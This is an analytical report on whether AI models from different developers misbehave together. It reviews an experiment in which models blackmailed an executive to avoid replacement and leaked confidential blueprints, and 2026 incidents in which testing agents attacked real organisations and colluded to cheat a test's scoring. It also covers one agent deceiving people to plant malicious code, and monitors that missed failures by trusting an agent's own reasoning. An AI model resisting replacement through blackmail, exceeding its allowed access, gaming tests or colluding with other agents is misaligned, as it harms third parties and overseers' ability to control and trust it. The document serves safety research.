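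The value of diversity also depends on what happens when systems disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a railway control system near Gothenburg that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An opponent would have had to make both programs wrong in the same way to cause a collision, but could have stopped the trains by fooling only one. A red signal is usually safe on a railway, but in the earlier example of an attack on a city's water supply, a disagreement that delays every decision could do as much damage as a wrong decision.

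## What models from different developers have done in unfamiliar situations

No test can reproduce an unprecedented crisis, but two kinds of evidence come much closer than tests on tumour slides or exam questions. Researchers have put models from several developers into the same invented emergency. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute were testing also took harmful actions against real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In both cases, people could still agree afterwards that the behaviour was wrong, so researchers can count the failures.

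### Sixteen models and a chance to blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from June 2025, tested 16 models from seven developers in the same role. Each was an email agent at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, the model read that an executive who was about to replace it with another system was having an affair. In another, a rival company asked it for confidential blueprints. In some versions, Anthropic also gave the model the goal of serving American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction. The emails made a harmful act look like the only way for the model to keep its position or achieve its goal. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model.

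| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
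| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Without a threat or a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked a document, once in 100 runs. A tester who had seen only those runs would have found the 16 models in almost perfect agreement, with too few failures to calculate how dependent their errors were. Sceptics predict this result for systems whose behaviour depends on what they could gain. The tester could not have known from those runs that Claude Opus 4 would blackmail someone almost every time it had a reason to, while Llama 4 Maverick almost never would.

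Knowing who made a model doesn't help much in predicting its behavior either. In the first column, the seven Claude models range from 10% to 96% and the three OpenAI models from 15% to 80%.

The table also shows how well behavior in one strange situation predicts behavior in another. Across the 16 models, the two blackmail columns correlate at 0.75, but the first blackmail column and the leak column correlate at only 0.46. With so few models, the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from about −0.05 to 0.78. Changing the temptation from blackmail to a leak weakened the prediction considerably, even though the same people wrote both scenarios and used the same goal.

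Anthropic concedes that the scenarios were contrived. They forced a choice between failure and harm, where a real agent would usually have other options. They also put the important facts side by side, so a model may have used the affair simply because it was there. To see whether this artificiality mattered, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4 another 500 times and asked it to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. Anthropic infers that more realistic scenarios might produce more misbehaviour. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the model sorted the runs itself. Whatever made it write that the situation was real may also have made it more likely to blackmail.

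Anthropic had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, misbehave. For the other developers' models, the experiment therefore resembles the attacks on image classifiers that an opponent prepares on one model and uses on another. The scenario transferred fully to Gemini 2.5 Flash and hardly at all to Qwen3. Anthropic didn't look for scenarios in which other models misbehave and Claude doesn't, so these data don't show how often a scenario that works on another model would fail on Claude.

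*I must delete the evidence* (2026) follows up on Anthropic's experiment, in which agents could harm the company that employed them. In the new study, the agents' goals served the company but conflicted with the law. The paper reports that agents covered up fraud and violent crime, and concludes that their alignment training has a gap. Because the agents faced a different temptation, the study extends Anthropic's experiment but does not replicate it.

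### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

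Seven hundred attackers are nothing like 700 independent systems making the same choice. If any two agents' behaviour has a correlation of ρ, then n agents carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 would reduce 700 agents to about ten, and copies of one model that send each other messages probably have a much higher correlation than that. Since OpenAI made both models, the attack also says nothing about whether different developers' models fail together.

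GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 (about 10%) of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI collected from users of the message board, twice its share of the attackers. Its copies may have joined the attack less often when they had the chance, or more of them may have stopped running before it began. Neither share is a failure rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many copies of each model OpenAI launched.

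*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

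| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Counting runs is fairer than counting actions, because most of the 17 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between 21% and 3% would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But they weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left behind. The lack of incidents among the other five models is only weak evidence that their rates are lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If they all shared its rate, there would be a 28% chance of seeing no incident in 44 runs.

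AISI's exercise is the best evidence here on models from different developers, because both developers' models faced the same challenge and could reach the real internet. It shows that the same kind of failure can occur in both, though probably at quite different rates. AISI doesn't report separate results for each version of the task, so we can't tell how often the models would fail together in the same version.

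Anthropic's own incidents involve only Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs and four models. Dividing six by 141,006 wouldn't give a useful failure rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs put a real target within a model's reach or how many runs each model had.

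Three of the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the run.

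Anthropic also varied the evidence the models saw, to find out what would stop them. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Mythos 5 hardly responded to stronger signs that the internet was real until those signs were unambiguous. So two models can do the same harm for different reasons, and evidence that stops one may not stop the other.

### Why did they behave alike?

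Models that behave alike may share a disposition, meaning a tendency they acquired from similar training. But they may also have faced the same flawed test or influenced each other, or people may have reported only the cases that look alike. Similar behaviour is evidence of a shared disposition only to the extent that these other explanations fail.

The way the tests were set up explains much of this behavior. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments for all of Anthropic's incidents, and in each one the prompt wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. Four models can fail after receiving the same false information without having much else in common. OpenAI and AISI used different tests with similar flaws. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt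 gave the agent the impression that its task was impossible to complete as intended. In all three cases, the testers had also switched off filters that normally block hacking.

A flawed test can't be the whole explanation, however. AISI reports that in some runs an agent exceeded its limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. In the blackmail experiment, every model received the same emails, yet blackmail rates ran from 0% to 96%, so the models' dispositions must differ. But details of the prompt matter about as much. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the blueprint scenario, its leak rate ranged from 2% to 84%. Explicitly forbidding such behaviour cut the same model's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

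Communication explains much of what happened at OpenAI. Among the agents on the message board, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them announced a way in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined partly to help the others. At least one refused, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of METR's account. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they followed each other's requests. Many more agents therefore failed together than would have failed separately, and testing isolated copies would not have revealed this.

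At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used them. Communication between agents can't explain Anthropic's incidents, because each run involved one agent working alone. It also can't explain the blackmail rates, because they come from separate runs.

Selective reporting affects all of the 2026 cases. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. On August 4, two testing organisations reported further cases involving Anthropic and OpenAI models (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The reports may be clustered only because many people started looking at the same time. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which came to light about seven months after it happened. A developer that hasn't searched its records will have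 nothing to report, so its absence from the list isn't evidence that its models are safer.

Developers also influence what outsiders learn. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR took no payment, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the account says so. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Anthropic later widened its own search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Selective reporting is therefore less of a worry for Claude than for models whose developers haven't published a comparable search.

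Even allowing for these explanations, many models from different developers probably share a tendency to sometimes do something harmful when they have a difficult goal and no permitted way to reach it. The blackmail experiment is the best evidence for this, because the models couldn't communicate and Anthropic reported the results for all 16 in its main test. But the tendency varies so much in strength with the model and the prompt that a failure rate from one situation would be a poor estimate of the rate in another.

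### Monitors that shared the agent's mistake

Anthropic ran several monitors on its incidents after the fact, and the results are the most useful evidence here for anyone who wants one AI system to catch another's failures. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning would have missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5, because the agent wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor, like the agent, treated that as true. The same monitor caught the other incidents. Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three main incidents.

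Like the two reviewers of the water-supply agent, the monitor depended on the agent's own account, so it failed along with the agent. In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the story that had built up around them. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise that a system was real. A copy of the same model with different information might therefore have been a better check than a separate monitor that read the agent's reasoning.

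METR had to accept a similar risk. The transcripts were so long that its investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, Sol did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but says it might not have noticed if it was.

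### Could earlier tests have predicted any of this?

Anthropic states that its pre-release checks did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators also reports being surprised. But Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same faults. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. The earlier tests revealed the kind of fault but not how severe it could become, which fits the view that causes carry over to new situations better than measured values do.

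These sources don't show whether similarity between models predicted which of them would misbehave in the same situations. Neither the blackmail study nor AISI's account compares the outcomes with earlier similarity scores, and METR's seven questions didn't include such a comparison. Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues measured similarity in 2025, before Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol existed. Ability alone wouldn't have predicted the leaks, since Claude Sonnet 4 leaked blueprints in 17% of runs and the older Sonnet 3.5 in 99%.

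The blackmail study's results can be used to estimate whether two models fail together more often than chance predicts. Suppose a company runs two models separately and faces one of the table's three situations at random. Based on their separate rates, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 would both misbehave 46% of the time if their failures were independent. Averaging their joint rate over the three situations gives 56%, because they tend to fail in the same ones. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Qwen3, the joint rate is 3%, compared with 6.6% expected by chance, because one mostly blackmails and the other mostly leaks. Researchers could calculate this difference for every pair of models and check whether the pairs with the most similar exam mistakes also exceed the chance rate by the most.

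Three situations are far too few to test whether similarity scores predict which models will fail together, and two of the three are versions of the same scenario. Researchers would need to run each model many times in dozens of different emergencies, after measuring similarity on the same versions of the models. They would also have to isolate the agents, give them identical prompts and safeguards, and publish the runs in which nothing happened.

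Researchers would need to test many models. If the relation were as weak as the one Tieman and Markou found between ordinary benchmarks, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 166 independent pairs of models. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, but these aren't independent because each model appears in 15 of them.

Real incidents could add cases that test designers might not think to invent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether copies colluded. If investigators also recorded how many copies of each model faced the same situation, other researchers could calculate failure rates and compare them with the similarity scores.
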